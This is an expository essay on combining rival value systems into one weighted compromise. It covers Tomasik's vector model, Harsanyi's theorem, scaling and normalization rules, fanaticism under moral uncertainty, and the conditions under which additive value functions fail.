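# Combining rival value systems into one weighted compromise, and where the method fails

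## The problem of choosing one action for several value systems

People who disagree about what is good often have to make one decision together. For example, a legislature passes one budget, and a valley either has a dam or does not. One proposal is to have each party score every possible action by how good it thinks the action is, multiply each party's scores by a weight for its size or power, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. The proposal belongs to ethics and to social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's judgements into one decision.

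In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) introduces the problem with two factions. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the animal suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitat. The two are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and Tomasik supposes that the winner can impose its values on everything humanity could ever reach. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

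The ecologists and welfarists could also make a deal. The ecologists may care more about the variety of species than about the number of organisms, and more about large animals than about termites. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that this deal might guarantee each side a value of about 60. The extra 10 is possible because the two sides do not want exact opposites, since the ecologists care little about some of the animals the welfarists most want to remove.

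### The basic terms

A *value system* is what a person or faction counts as good or bad, and how much. The welfarists, for instance, count animal suffering as very bad and would accept the loss of habitat to reduce it. An *outcome dimension* is something that can increase or decrease and that matters in at least one value system, such as the number of surviving species.

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by one value system, like the 100 that each faction assigns to victory. A better outcome has a higher utility, but an outcome that is twice as good need not have twice the utility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*). The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The same article gives the example of a physician choosing among three drugs for a minor skin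 complaint. Drug A is certain to bring a partial cure, with a utility of 90. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure (100) and the other kills the patient (−100), but she cannot tell which is which. Each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so she should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug.

The *feasible set* contains every outcome the parties can reach with the resources and physical means they have. It does not include a world that keeps every habitat untouched and also clears most of them, so the two factions cannot both get 100. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, such as the move from fighting (50 each) to the deal (60 each). The *Pareto frontier* consists of the feasible outcomes from which no such improvement is possible.

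Tomasik gives an illustrative formula for the frontier between the two factions: the ecologists' utility is 100 minus the square of the welfarists' utility divided by 100. If the welfarists get 60, the ecologists can have 100 − 3600/100 = 64, so the 60–60 deal falls slightly short of the frontier. Every point on the curve between (50, 75) and roughly (71, 50) is at least as good for both sides as fighting. None of these points is a Pareto improvement on another, so choosing among them requires some other rule, such as a weighted sum.

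Real parties often fight anyway. One explanation Tomasik considers is that the sides may disagree about who would win. If each faction thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will refuse any deal worth less than 70 to it. No point on the curve satisfies both, because the point worth 70 to the welfarists is worth only 51 to the ecologists.

That is a disagreement about a fact, and evidence could in principle resolve it. Tomasik separates such disputes from conflicts of values, which he expects to last longer. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, supports him by arguing that people would probably not come to share one moral view even with superintelligent advisers. They would start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting, and many would not want to act on the result. If there are no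 objective moral facts, even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The essay is somewhat more hopeful about agreement if there are such facts. This forecast rests on argument and cannot be tested yet, but a way to compromise is needed regardless, because the factions that exist now have not converged.

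### Where the proposal came from

The picture of a space with many dimensions goes back to the economist Robin Hanson's *Policy Tug-O-War*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2007. Hanson imagined all possible policies as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, with the status quo as one point. The task of policy analysis is to learn which directions from that point lead to better policies. Public debate uses very few of the dimensions. Hanson cited the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. He compared these few dimensions to ropes in a tug-of-war and advised anyone who wants to improve policy to pull a rope sideways. On taxes, that means asking whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, and leaving alone the overall rate and the share paid by the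 rich. Few people resist such a pull, but Econlib's reply, *Robin Hanson writes* (2007), warned that someone who shows loyalty to neither team looks like a freak to both.

Hanson's post contains a space and directions in it, but no weights for the factions and no sum. Tomasik added the value systems in his 2013 essay (last updated in 2018). His dimensions are mostly things that people might value for their own sake, such as happiness, knowledge and complexity, though he also includes paperclips. He wrote each value system as a vector, a list with one weight for each dimension, and scored a change in the world by its dot product with that vector. His diagram shows two value systems that point in opposite directions on one dimension and in the same direction on the other. Hanson's sideways pull becomes a trade here, in which the party that cares more about the shared dimension accepts a loss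 on the disputed one to win the other party's agreement.

Adrian Hutter then suggested to Tomasik that the length of each vector could stand for the number of people who hold the value system. Tomasik added that it could instead stand for the faction's power. He asked whether the sum of these vectors would be "a natural power-weighted compromise solution" and answered that in some cases it seems to be. He also named several limits. Resources and physical reality restrict which combinations anyone can achieve. A faction that can do its rival a favour at little loss to itself has bargaining leverage that its power alone does not measure. A vector cannot express an aversion to risk, or any value system that is more than a linear sum of its components. The proposal takes up a few paragraphs of a long essay, and it is fairer to read it as a sketch than as a theory he set out to defend.

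Muñoz (2024) reports in *12 Open Questions about Multidimensional Value* that philosophers increasingly model value as a vector of real numbers. In his example, coffee is (10, 5) and tea is (5, 10), because coffee is better in one way and tea in another. Philosophers often use vectors this way, to describe the thing being valued, while Tomasik uses them to describe what the valuing person cares about. Muñoz treats addition as only one of several ways to compare such vectors, and one of his open questions is whether some dimensions of value can't be added together at all.

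### People, moral theories and the values of one person

The same formula turns up in three problems that are easy to confuse. For an action *a* it reads

W(*a*) = w₁u₁(*a*) + w₂u₂(*a*) + … + wₙuₙ(*a*),

where u₁(*a*) is the utility of the action by the first value system, w₁ is the weight of that value system, and so on through the list.

In a compromise between people or factions, each side's weight represents its power or how many people hold its values, not a judgement about who is right. A faction's weight therefore changes when it gains members or money. Tomasik stresses that a party can have good reason to compromise even if it doesn't care about the other side's aims, or fears them.

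A single person can face a similar problem when she is unsure which moral theory is true. Following the theory she finds most probable can look reckless, as in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose she thinks it 49% likely that the members of some animal species matter morally, and she can give a human being a very slight benefit by harming those animals massively. By the theory she finds most probable, she should go ahead. Many philosophers therefore prefer to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*: score each action by every theory, multiply each score by her credence in that theory (how probable she thinks it is), and add the results. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, formulate this as a social choice problem, with theories in place of people and credences in place of voters' weights. They note that social choice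 theorists already know the rule as weighted utilitarianism. The weights here are probabilities, so a good argument should change them but military force should not.

Szabo and colleagues also show how the sum can go wrong. A firefighting robot has time for one of two rooms. In the room on the right lies one person who will die without help. In the room on the left there may be four people, with a probability of 50%, so that going left saves two on average. The utilitarian scores are −1 for left and −2 for right. The other theory treats the rescue of a person in visible danger as a near-absolute duty, and its scores are −10,000 for left and −1,000 for right. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in the duty. The totals are:

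- left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right because of a theory in which it has almost no confidence. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism and propose replacing the sum with other rules, such as a weighted median. But the result depends heavily on the size of the numbers. Dividing the duty's scores by 10,000 changes the totals to −1.00 for left and about −1.98 for right, so the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues reject this rescaling because they assume that both theories' scores are already on one scale and that the duty's stakes really are that much higher. Anyone who doubts that assumption will see the scale as the problem and may have no objection to adding the scores.

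The third problem arises for anyone who cares about several things at once, even someone with no moral doubts and no opponents. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) covers automated planning with more than one objective, where each weight in a linear sum measures an objective's relative importance. It also describes cases in which users find it too hard to state weights in advance, so the software computes a set of good plans and lets them choose. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with inferring values from observed choices, uses 2x + y as an example of one agent's value system, with the first value given twice the weight of the second. Here the weights are part of the value system, and they change only if the agent comes to care about different things.

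Results about one of these problems do not always apply to another, even though the formula is the same. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of modest conditions, one of which is that the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not apply to the moral values that one person weighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains her point that a moral criterion can rank the same options in only one way, while a voter might rank them in many, so a rule for weighing such criteria need not handle rankings that could never occur.

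### The steps of the method

Applied to factions, the method has five steps.

1. **Represent.** Write each value system as a list of weights on the outcome dimensions, or as a utility for each outcome. More than one list can describe the same values: 4x + 2y ranks everything exactly as 2x + y does.
2. **Scale.** Find a rule that makes one unit of one party's score comparable with one unit of another's. Tomasik set victory at 100 and defeat at 0 for both factions, which is convenient but does not show that they have equally much at stake. The step is unavoidable. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that numbers for the strength of each person's preferences do not by themselves get around Arrow's result, and that the numbers must also be comparable between people.
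3. **Add.** Decide that the parties' scores should go into a sum at all, and not into a median, a product or a vote.
4. **Weight.** Choose the number that multiplies each party's score. In the calculation this comes before the addition. It also depends on the scale, because doubling a faction's weight and halving its scores leaves every total as it was. Muñoz raises the same difficulty about dimensions of value, and asks whether there is any fact about which of two such models is the correct one.
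5. **Choose.** Take the action with the highest total among those that are feasible. The summed vector shows only which direction would be best if the parties could move freely, and limited resources may not allow a move in that direction.

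## Writing a value system as a vector and scoring an action

In Tomasik's example, a value system is a vector of weights on four outcome dimensions: happiness, knowledge, complexity and the number of paperclips. Hedonistic utilitarians, who count only happiness as good for its own sake, have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Another person, who also cares about knowledge and complexity, has the vector (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). The first three weights are in a ratio of about 10 to 2 to 3, and Tomasik has scaled them to give the vector a length of one.

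Suppose an action adds 2 units of happiness, 1 unit of complexity and 4 paperclips, and destroys 1 unit of knowledge. The change is (+2, −1, +1, +4). To get the dot product, multiply each weight by the change in the same dimension and add the results:

- hedonistic utilitarian: 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2
- other person: 0.94 × 2 + 0.19 × (−1) + 0.28 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 1.97

The two scores are nearly the same, but their components differ. For the second person, the gain in complexity (0.28) slightly outweighs the lost knowledge (0.19). The paperclips add nothing to either score.

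### Length and angle

Tomasik also describes the score as the scalar projection of the change onto the value vector. If both are drawn as arrows from the same point, a perpendicular from the tip of the change meets the value vector's line at a second point. The scalar projection is the distance between these two points, with a minus sign if the second point lies in the direction opposite to the value vector.

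The dot product equals this distance multiplied by the length of the value vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The two numbers are the same only for vectors of length one. If the utilitarian's vector were (2, 0, 0, 0), the dot product would double to 4 while the projection stayed at 2. A compromise needs the dot product because a vector's length is meant to represent a faction's size or power. The projection doesn't depend on that length, so it would give a faction of a million people no more weight than a faction of ten.

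The angle between two people's value vectors roughly measures how far they disagree. For vectors of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle. Here it is 0.94, so the angle is about 20 degrees. At 0 degrees the two people rank all changes alike, and at 180 degrees every gain for one is a loss for the other. If one person values only paperclips and another only staples, their vectors are at 90 degrees. If changes were equally likely to point in every direction, two people 20 degrees apart would disagree in 20/180 of cases, or one in nine, about whether a change was an improvement.

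But the angle depends on the units. If we measure knowledge in units ten times larger, each unit is worth ten times as much, and the second person's weight on it rises from 0.19 to 1.9. The angle between the two vectors is then 64 degrees, although neither person's values have changed. The angle is informative only if we have a reason to treat one unit of happiness and one unit of knowledge as changes of similar size.

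### What the linear form assumes

A dot product fixes the rate at which one dimension trades off against another. The second person would accept the loss of about five units of knowledge for one unit of happiness (0.94/0.19), whether the world had much knowledge or little. The dimensions also don't interact, so a unit of happiness is worth the same however much knowledge accompanies it. Finally, enough of any positively weighted dimension can make up for any loss in another. Many real values break at least one of these rules, for instance when each further unit of something matters less than the one before.

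Decision analysts have studied a weaker form, the additive value function

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

Each dimension still contributes separately, but its contribution need not be proportional to the amount; it could be the square root of the amount, for example. Hedden and Muñoz (2024) point out in *Dimensions of Value* that (49, 49) then beats (100, 0) by 7 + 7 = 14 to 10, although a plain sum favours (100, 0) by 100 to 98. The linear form is the special case in which every vᵢ is a weight times an amount.

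Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, restate the standard condition for additivity, which goes back to Debreu (1960) and Keeney and Raiffa (1976). Technical conditions aside, a person who values outcomes on at least three dimensions has an additive value function if and only if the dimensions are *mutually preferentially independent*. For any group of dimensions, her preferences among combinations of amounts in that group must not depend on the fixed amounts of the other dimensions. Someone who would give up two units of happiness for a unit of knowledge in a complex world, but only one in a simple world, violates the condition. With only two dimensions, the condition hardly restricts how a person trades one against the other, so a stronger condition is needed.

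Preferential independence guarantees that the sum ranks options correctly. A compromise needs more than a correct ranking, as one of Smith and Dyer's examples helps to show. A person values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is health on a scale from 0 to 1, l is the number of years and u(c) depends on consumption. Let u(c) be 1. Raising health from 0.5 to 1 then adds 1 to the value of a four-year life and 3 to the value of a 36-year life. Health, years and consumption are mutually preferentially independent here, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c), that ranks all lives as before. But on the logarithmic scale, the same improvement in health adds 0.69 to the value of each life.

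Someone choosing alone could use either formula. Once another party's score is added, it matters a lot whether the improvement counts as 3 or as 0.69. The values must therefore also satisfy *difference independence*, which means that the size of an improvement in one dimension doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The health example fails this condition because better health is worth more in a longer life.

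Smith and Dyer find that analysts often assume difference independence without saying so. In the health example, an analyst might ask which level of health is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6, but the answer consistent with the correct additive formula is 0.447. An additive function built from the natural answers can rank lives in the wrong order. Real decisions can depend on such functions. One that Smith and Dyer discuss had 134 attributes and helped the US Air Force compare 43 concepts for future systems.

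Some economists doubt that the size of an improvement means anything, because no choice between two options reveals it. Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. Smith first thought to avoid the problem by asking how much a person would pay for each improvement. Dyer replied that the usual way of adding up such payments already assumes that difference independence holds and that value is linear in money. Smith and Dyer eventually agreed that practitioners should check both independence conditions before adding anything.

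### Whether different goods fit in one vector

Philosophers have asked the more basic question of whether goods as different as pleasure and knowledge can be entries in one list of numbers at all. Part of the difficulty is the word "dimension". Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which a thing can be good or bad, and which affects its overall value. The duration of an experience does not qualify, since a pain and a pleasure can last equally long but only the pleasure is good. Tomasik's outcome dimensions are plain quantities, like duration, and the weight each value vector gives a quantity makes it good, bad or indifferent.

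Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that A is better overall than B if it is better along one dimension and at least as good along all the others. Any sum with positive weights obeys this principle. The philosopher Ruth Chang has objected that extra pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it. If a life has 50 of pleasure and 50 of meaning, and its pleasure rises to 100, a positively weighted sum of those two dimensions has to count the change as an improvement. Hedden and Muñoz suggest treating balance as a third dimension, equal for instance to −2 times the gap between the other two. The lives become (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), and with equal weights the balanced life scores 100 and the unbalanced one 50.

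This reply saves the sum but creates two problems. Changing the balance of a life means changing its pleasure or meaning, so the parties can't trade the new dimension separately. And if any awkward feature of a value system may become a dimension, every value system can be made linear. In the extreme case, each faction gets one dimension that is its own utility, and its value vector has a 1 in that dimension and zeros elsewhere. The vector then doesn't show what the faction cares about or where a trade might be possible.

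Some goods may also not come in amounts. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest that pleasure might have a true zero and meaningful ratios, as length does, while preference satisfaction might have only meaningful differences, like temperature in Celsius, and the contemplation of beauty might have only an order. If complexity can only be ranked, a unit of complexity has no fixed size, so a weight of 0.28 per unit is meaningless.

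Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. It covers dimensions that fall into groups with different types of scale, where amounts in one group cannot be compared with amounts in another. Suppose a rule always gives a complete ranking based only on the dimensions, favours whatever is better on all of them, and never reverses a ranking because of an arbitrarily small change. Under Khmelnitskaya's conditions, the ranking must then depend on one group alone. Hedden and Nebel trace this result to her requirement that the ranking stay the same when each group's numbers are rescaled separately. Value vectors do not have to meet that requirement. When someone measures knowledge in smaller units, the weight on knowledge shrinks to match, and every score stays the same. This helps with units, but a dimension that has only an order still needs some other treatment.

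Even when every dimension has a proper scale, a person may have no exact rate at which she would trade one good for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the standard example, from Joseph Raz. Someone is choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, but a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either. A single value vector cannot reproduce this pattern because it gives each career a score, and when two scores are tied, any small increase in one breaks the tie.

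Philosophers explain the case in several ways. One view is that the careers have an exact ranking that we don't know. John Broome and others hold that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Derek Parfit thought that the careers could be imprecisely equal, and Chang thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. The method can handle ignorance or vagueness fairly easily by using a range of vectors instead of one. If a unit of happiness is worth between four and six units of knowledge, a gain of five units of knowledge is better than a gain of one unit of happiness at the low end of the range and worse at the high end. Raising the happiness gain to 1.05 units changes neither result. However, a compromise built from such ranges will sometimes have no single winner.

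A range of weights does not help where one good *trumps* another, meaning that any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. If the amounts are unlimited, no finite weight on the first good is large enough. One alternative to addition that Muñoz lists is a lexical ordering, which compares options on one dimension first and uses the next only to break ties. A faction whose values have that form cannot state them as a value vector, though a very large weight may be close enough if the amounts at stake are small.

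### Putting the vectors on a common scale

Even if every faction has written down a satisfactory vector, the vectors still need a common scale, because a faction can multiply all its weights by ten without changing its own ranking. Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known argument for adding utilities, does not provide that scale.

Tomasik's unit vectors suggest scaling every value vector to a length of one before multiplying it by a faction weight. This stops a faction from inflating its numbers, but it makes the result depend on the units of the dimensions. Suppose a hedonist values only happiness, with the vector (1, 0), and a second person gives a unit of happiness and a unit of knowledge the same weight. At length one, the second person's vector is (0.71, 0.71). A change of +1 in each dimension then scores 1 for the hedonist and 1.41 for the second person.

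If we measure knowledge in units ten times smaller, each unit is worth a tenth as much to her. Her weights on happiness and knowledge are then in the ratio 1 to 0.1, and scaling them to length one gives about (0.995, 0.0995). The same change is now +1 of happiness and +10 of knowledge, so her score is 1.99, while the hedonist's is still 1.

The choice of units can change whether the parties accept a policy. Suppose a policy adds 5 units of happiness and destroys 11 of the original units of knowledge, and the two people have equal weight. In the original units, the hedonist scores the policy at +5 and the other person scores it at −4.24, so the total is +0.76 and they accept it. In the smaller units, the hedonist still scores it at +5 but the other person scores it at −5.97, so the total is −0.97 and they reject it.

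One way around this is to scale the scores of options rather than the weights. Tomasik's 0-to-100 scale for the ecologists and welfarists already does this by equalising the *range*, the gap between each party's best and worst outcomes. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare this rule with several others. They write mainly about a person who is uncertain between moral theories, but they expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. They favour equalising the *variance*, the average squared distance of a party's scores from their mean. They do this by dividing each party's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

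Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge each rule by the principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal influence on what she does. A theory that scores all options the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its list of scores is from the nearest uniform list. Suppose one theory scores two options at −4 and 1, and another scores them at 3 and 4. The nearest uniform lists are (−1.5, −1.5) and (3.5, 3.5). The straight-line distance is 3.54 for the first theory and 0.71 for the second, so the first has five times as much influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising it means equalising the variance.

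The result depends on the choice of distance, and using the largest gap in any single option leads to equal ranges instead. The paper's other argument is based on voting power, measured by how much a theory gains, by its own scores, from a tiny increase in the person's confidence in it. Making this gain equal for all theories again requires equal variances. But counting only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much better the new decision is, leads to a different measure of spread. Both arguments therefore support using variance, but each relies on a choice that someone could reasonably make differently.

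If a faction's values are linear and the options vary independently in each dimension, the variance of its scores is the sum of each dimension's variance times the square of the faction's weight on it. When each dimension is measured in units of its own standard deviation, every dimension has variance 1, so scaling the weight vectors to unit length gives all factions' scores the same variance. This also removes the trouble with knowledge, because using units ten times smaller makes the weight a tenth as large and the standard deviation ten times as large, which leaves their product unchanged. But the scale now depends on which options are being compared.

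### Objections to equal ranges and variances

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli have both objected that rules of this kind are arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average as the gap between the best and the worst. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply with pairs of theories that are mirror images. One theory places most options near the top of its scale and a few far below, and the other does the reverse. The two should have equal influence, but a rule based on the best and the average gives one of them much more. This argument rules out some rival rules but not equal ranges, which treat mirror images alike.

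Their argument against equal ranges uses the example of Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. In her utilitarianism, the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Equal ranges make a lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie. This would hold even if her confidence in the ban were 0.000001%. Equal ranges favor theories that sort all options into "permitted" and "forbidden", because these theories put every violation at the very bottom of the scale.

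Scaling the theories to equal variance reduces the advantage. Suppose there are a hundred options, and one theory scores half of them at 0 and half at 1. A second theory scores one at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so after scaling, the gap between best and worst is about seven times wider for the second theory.

One can also reject equal say itself. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that more may be at stake under some theories than others. The objection has less force when the parties are factions of people, who can complain of unfair treatment. But a faction that cares intensely about a decision can also complain if scaling makes its stakes no greater than anyone else's.

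The parties also have to settle which options the range or variance covers. *Narrow* scaling uses only the options in the decision at hand, which can make the combined ranking circular. Suppose three theories score options A, B and C at (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0), with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. When only two options are available, narrow scaling gives every theory the same gap between them, so the option backed by more total weight wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Narrow scaling also prevents a theory's scores from showing that one decision is more important than another.

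*Broad* scaling, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer, uses every decision that might come up, weighted by its probability. They take these probabilities from the person's priors, meaning her beliefs before she has learned anything about the world. Rival factions may have different priors, so they would first have to agree on a common set. Broad scaling is also hard to apply, because few people know where a given option falls among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this difficulty because they aim to say which choice is correct, not to provide a procedure for finding it.

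### An extra option that changes the winner

Narrow scaling has a more practical weakness. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) illustrates it with a grant-maker named Abdullah, who is uncertain between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. His four applications are for cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, the local eradication of a disease that affects mostly humans but also some animals, and migraine research that would inject rats with one randomly chosen chemical after another.

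We give the two theories equal weight and rescale each theory's scores so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The table shows the original scores and the totals after rescaling.

| Application | All-species score | Humans-only score | Total with three applications | Total with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.857 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
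| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 1.400 | 1.829 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 | – | 0.000 |

With three applications, disease eradication wins easily. Adding the rat experiments widens the all-species theory's range from 10 points to 70, so its five-point lead for disease eradication over cash transfers shrinks from half of the range to a fourteenth. The humans-only range does not change, so that theory's one-point lead for cash transfers is now enough to put them first. Abdullah would never fund the rat experiments, which score lower than cash transfers under both theories, but including them changes what he does fund. Equalising variances instead of ranges produces the same reversal.

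Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose measuring the spread only among options on the Pareto frontier. The rat experiments are not on it, so including them doesn't change the scale, and disease eradication wins either way. Broad scaling would also prevent the reversal here, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would also like the result not to depend on whether the set of all possible options contains hopeless ones.

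The remedy can fail when one side likes an extreme option. Suppose the fourth application scores 21 by the all-species theory and −40 by the humans-only theory. It is on the frontier because its all-species score is the highest. The ranges are now 11 and 50, and the totals are 1.00 for cash transfers, 1.71 for the leaflets, 1.43 for disease eradication and 1.00 for the fourth application. The leaflets win, although nothing about them has changed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on related research, states more generally that unless one party dictates the outcome, no scaling rule that selects Pareto-optimal options is independent of irrelevant alternatives. Under any such rule, a faction may also be able to gain by misreporting its scores.

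## Adding the vectors and what justifies a weighted sum

With every value vector on a common scale, the parties multiply each vector by its faction weight and add the results. They can then score an action with the summed vector, or they can score it with each faction's own vector and add the weighted scores. Both procedures always give the same number. For two factions with value vectors **a** and **b**, faction weights w₁ and w₂, and a change **x**,

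(w₁**a** + w₂**b**) · **x** = w₁(**a** · **x**) + w₂(**b** · **x**).

For example, if Tomasik's hedonistic utilitarian, whose vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), has a weight of 2 and the person with the vector (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0) has a weight of 1, the weighted sum is (2.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). Under this sum, the change (+2, −1, +1, +4) scores 5.88 − 0.19 + 0.28 = 5.97. Weighting and adding their separate scores of 2 and 1.97 gives the same result, 2 × 2 + 1 × 1.97 = 5.97.

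Adding vectors is therefore weighted utilitarianism with value systems in place of people. Any argument for adding utilities is also an argument for adding vectors, if each faction's utility is linear in the outcome dimensions.

### When a dispute cancels out

Suppose faction A has the vector (1, 0.5) and faction B has (−1, 1.5), and they have equal weight. They want opposite things on the first dimension and the same thing on the second. The angle between their vectors is about 97 degrees, so they would disagree about slightly more than half of all random changes. But the vectors sum to (0, 2), because the disputed dimension cancels and leaves only the one they agree on.

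The table shows four changes that all add one unit of the agreed dimension.

| Change | A's score | B's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1.5, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

In the second row, B concedes half a unit on the first dimension, so it loses 0.5 there but gains 1.5 on the second. A and B each have a net gain of 1. In the last row, B concedes so much that it would be better off with no change. The total is 2 in every row, so the summed vector shows that the parties should improve the second dimension but not how far either should give way on the first.

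In Hanson's tug-of-war, the first dimension is the rope and the second is the sideways direction. The change (0, 1) is a pure sideways pull, while (0.5, 1) combines it with a concession along the rope. In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson favours leaving the rope alone partly because he thinks a person should have little confidence that she knows better than others which way to pull on the few issues that everyone fights over. Cancellation gives a different reason, which holds even if both factions know exactly what they want. But it depends on the weights. If A has twice B's weight, the sum is (1, 2.5), and the best direction includes a pull on the rope in A's favour.

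### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this explains why the parties should add their scores and not, say, multiply them. The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set it out, the theorem has three premises:

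1. Each individual's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The group's preferences among lotteries satisfy them too.
3. The group respects unanimity. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If at least one individual prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

The axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They require a complete and consistent ranking of lotteries, with no sudden jumps when probabilities change slightly. They also require *independence*, which means that someone who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for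 its zero and its unit, as with a temperature scale.

Harsanyi's conclusion is that the group's utility for any lottery *p* is

W(*p*) = a₁U₁(*p*) + … + aₙUₙ(*p*) + b,

where every weight aᵢ is positive and b is a constant.

The proof is easiest to see with two people. Each lottery is a point on a graph, with the first person's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second person's on the vertical axis. If two lotteries are at the same point, both people are indifferent between them, so by the third premise they are equally good for the group. The group's utility therefore depends only on the point's position.

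If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of the two lotteries, so the new point is halfway between the old ones. The group also maximises expected utility, so its utility is halfway too. The same holds for any other odds, so the group's utility changes at a steady rate along every straight line. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. Points that are equally good for the group therefore lie on parallel straight lines. The group prefers any point that is better for one person and no worse for the other, so these lines slope downwards and both weights are positive.

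The group's best option is the point where the highest of these lines just touches the feasible set. Such a line is called a *supporting line*, and its slope gives the ratio of the weights. On Tomasik's illustrative frontier for the welfarists and ecologists, the slope at (60, 64) is −1.2. That point therefore has the highest weighted sum, 136, when the welfarists have a weight of 1.2 and the ecologists a weight of 1. With equal weights, the best point is (50, 75), where the slope is −1.

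### A version that does not assume group preferences

Harsanyi's second premise is a strong assumption for rival factions, because they have no shared preferences yet and it is not obvious that they should want any. *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, presents a related result that does not need this premise. The post credits Stuart Armstrong with an earlier statement of the result. It applies the result mainly to one person who cares about several things, such as her own welfare, her family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, but the mathematics is the same for factions.

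The theorem starts with a set of possible policies and several functions, each measuring how well a policy does by one set of values. It assumes that the parties can mix any two policies. This means that for any probability α, there is a third policy that scores α times the first policy's score plus 1 − α times the second's, by every set of values. Choosing between the two policies at random meets this condition. Under this assumption, every policy on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the values, with non-negative weights. The proof again uses a supporting line. Mixing fills in any dents in the feasible set, and a set without dents has a supporting line at every point of its frontier.

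Without the mixing condition, a weighted sum can miss options on the Pareto frontier. Suppose there are only three options, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to two parties. The third is on the frontier, but no weighted sum selects it. If the weights add to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme options scores at least 5, while the third scores 4. If the parties can toss a coin between the extremes, each can expect 5, so (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier.

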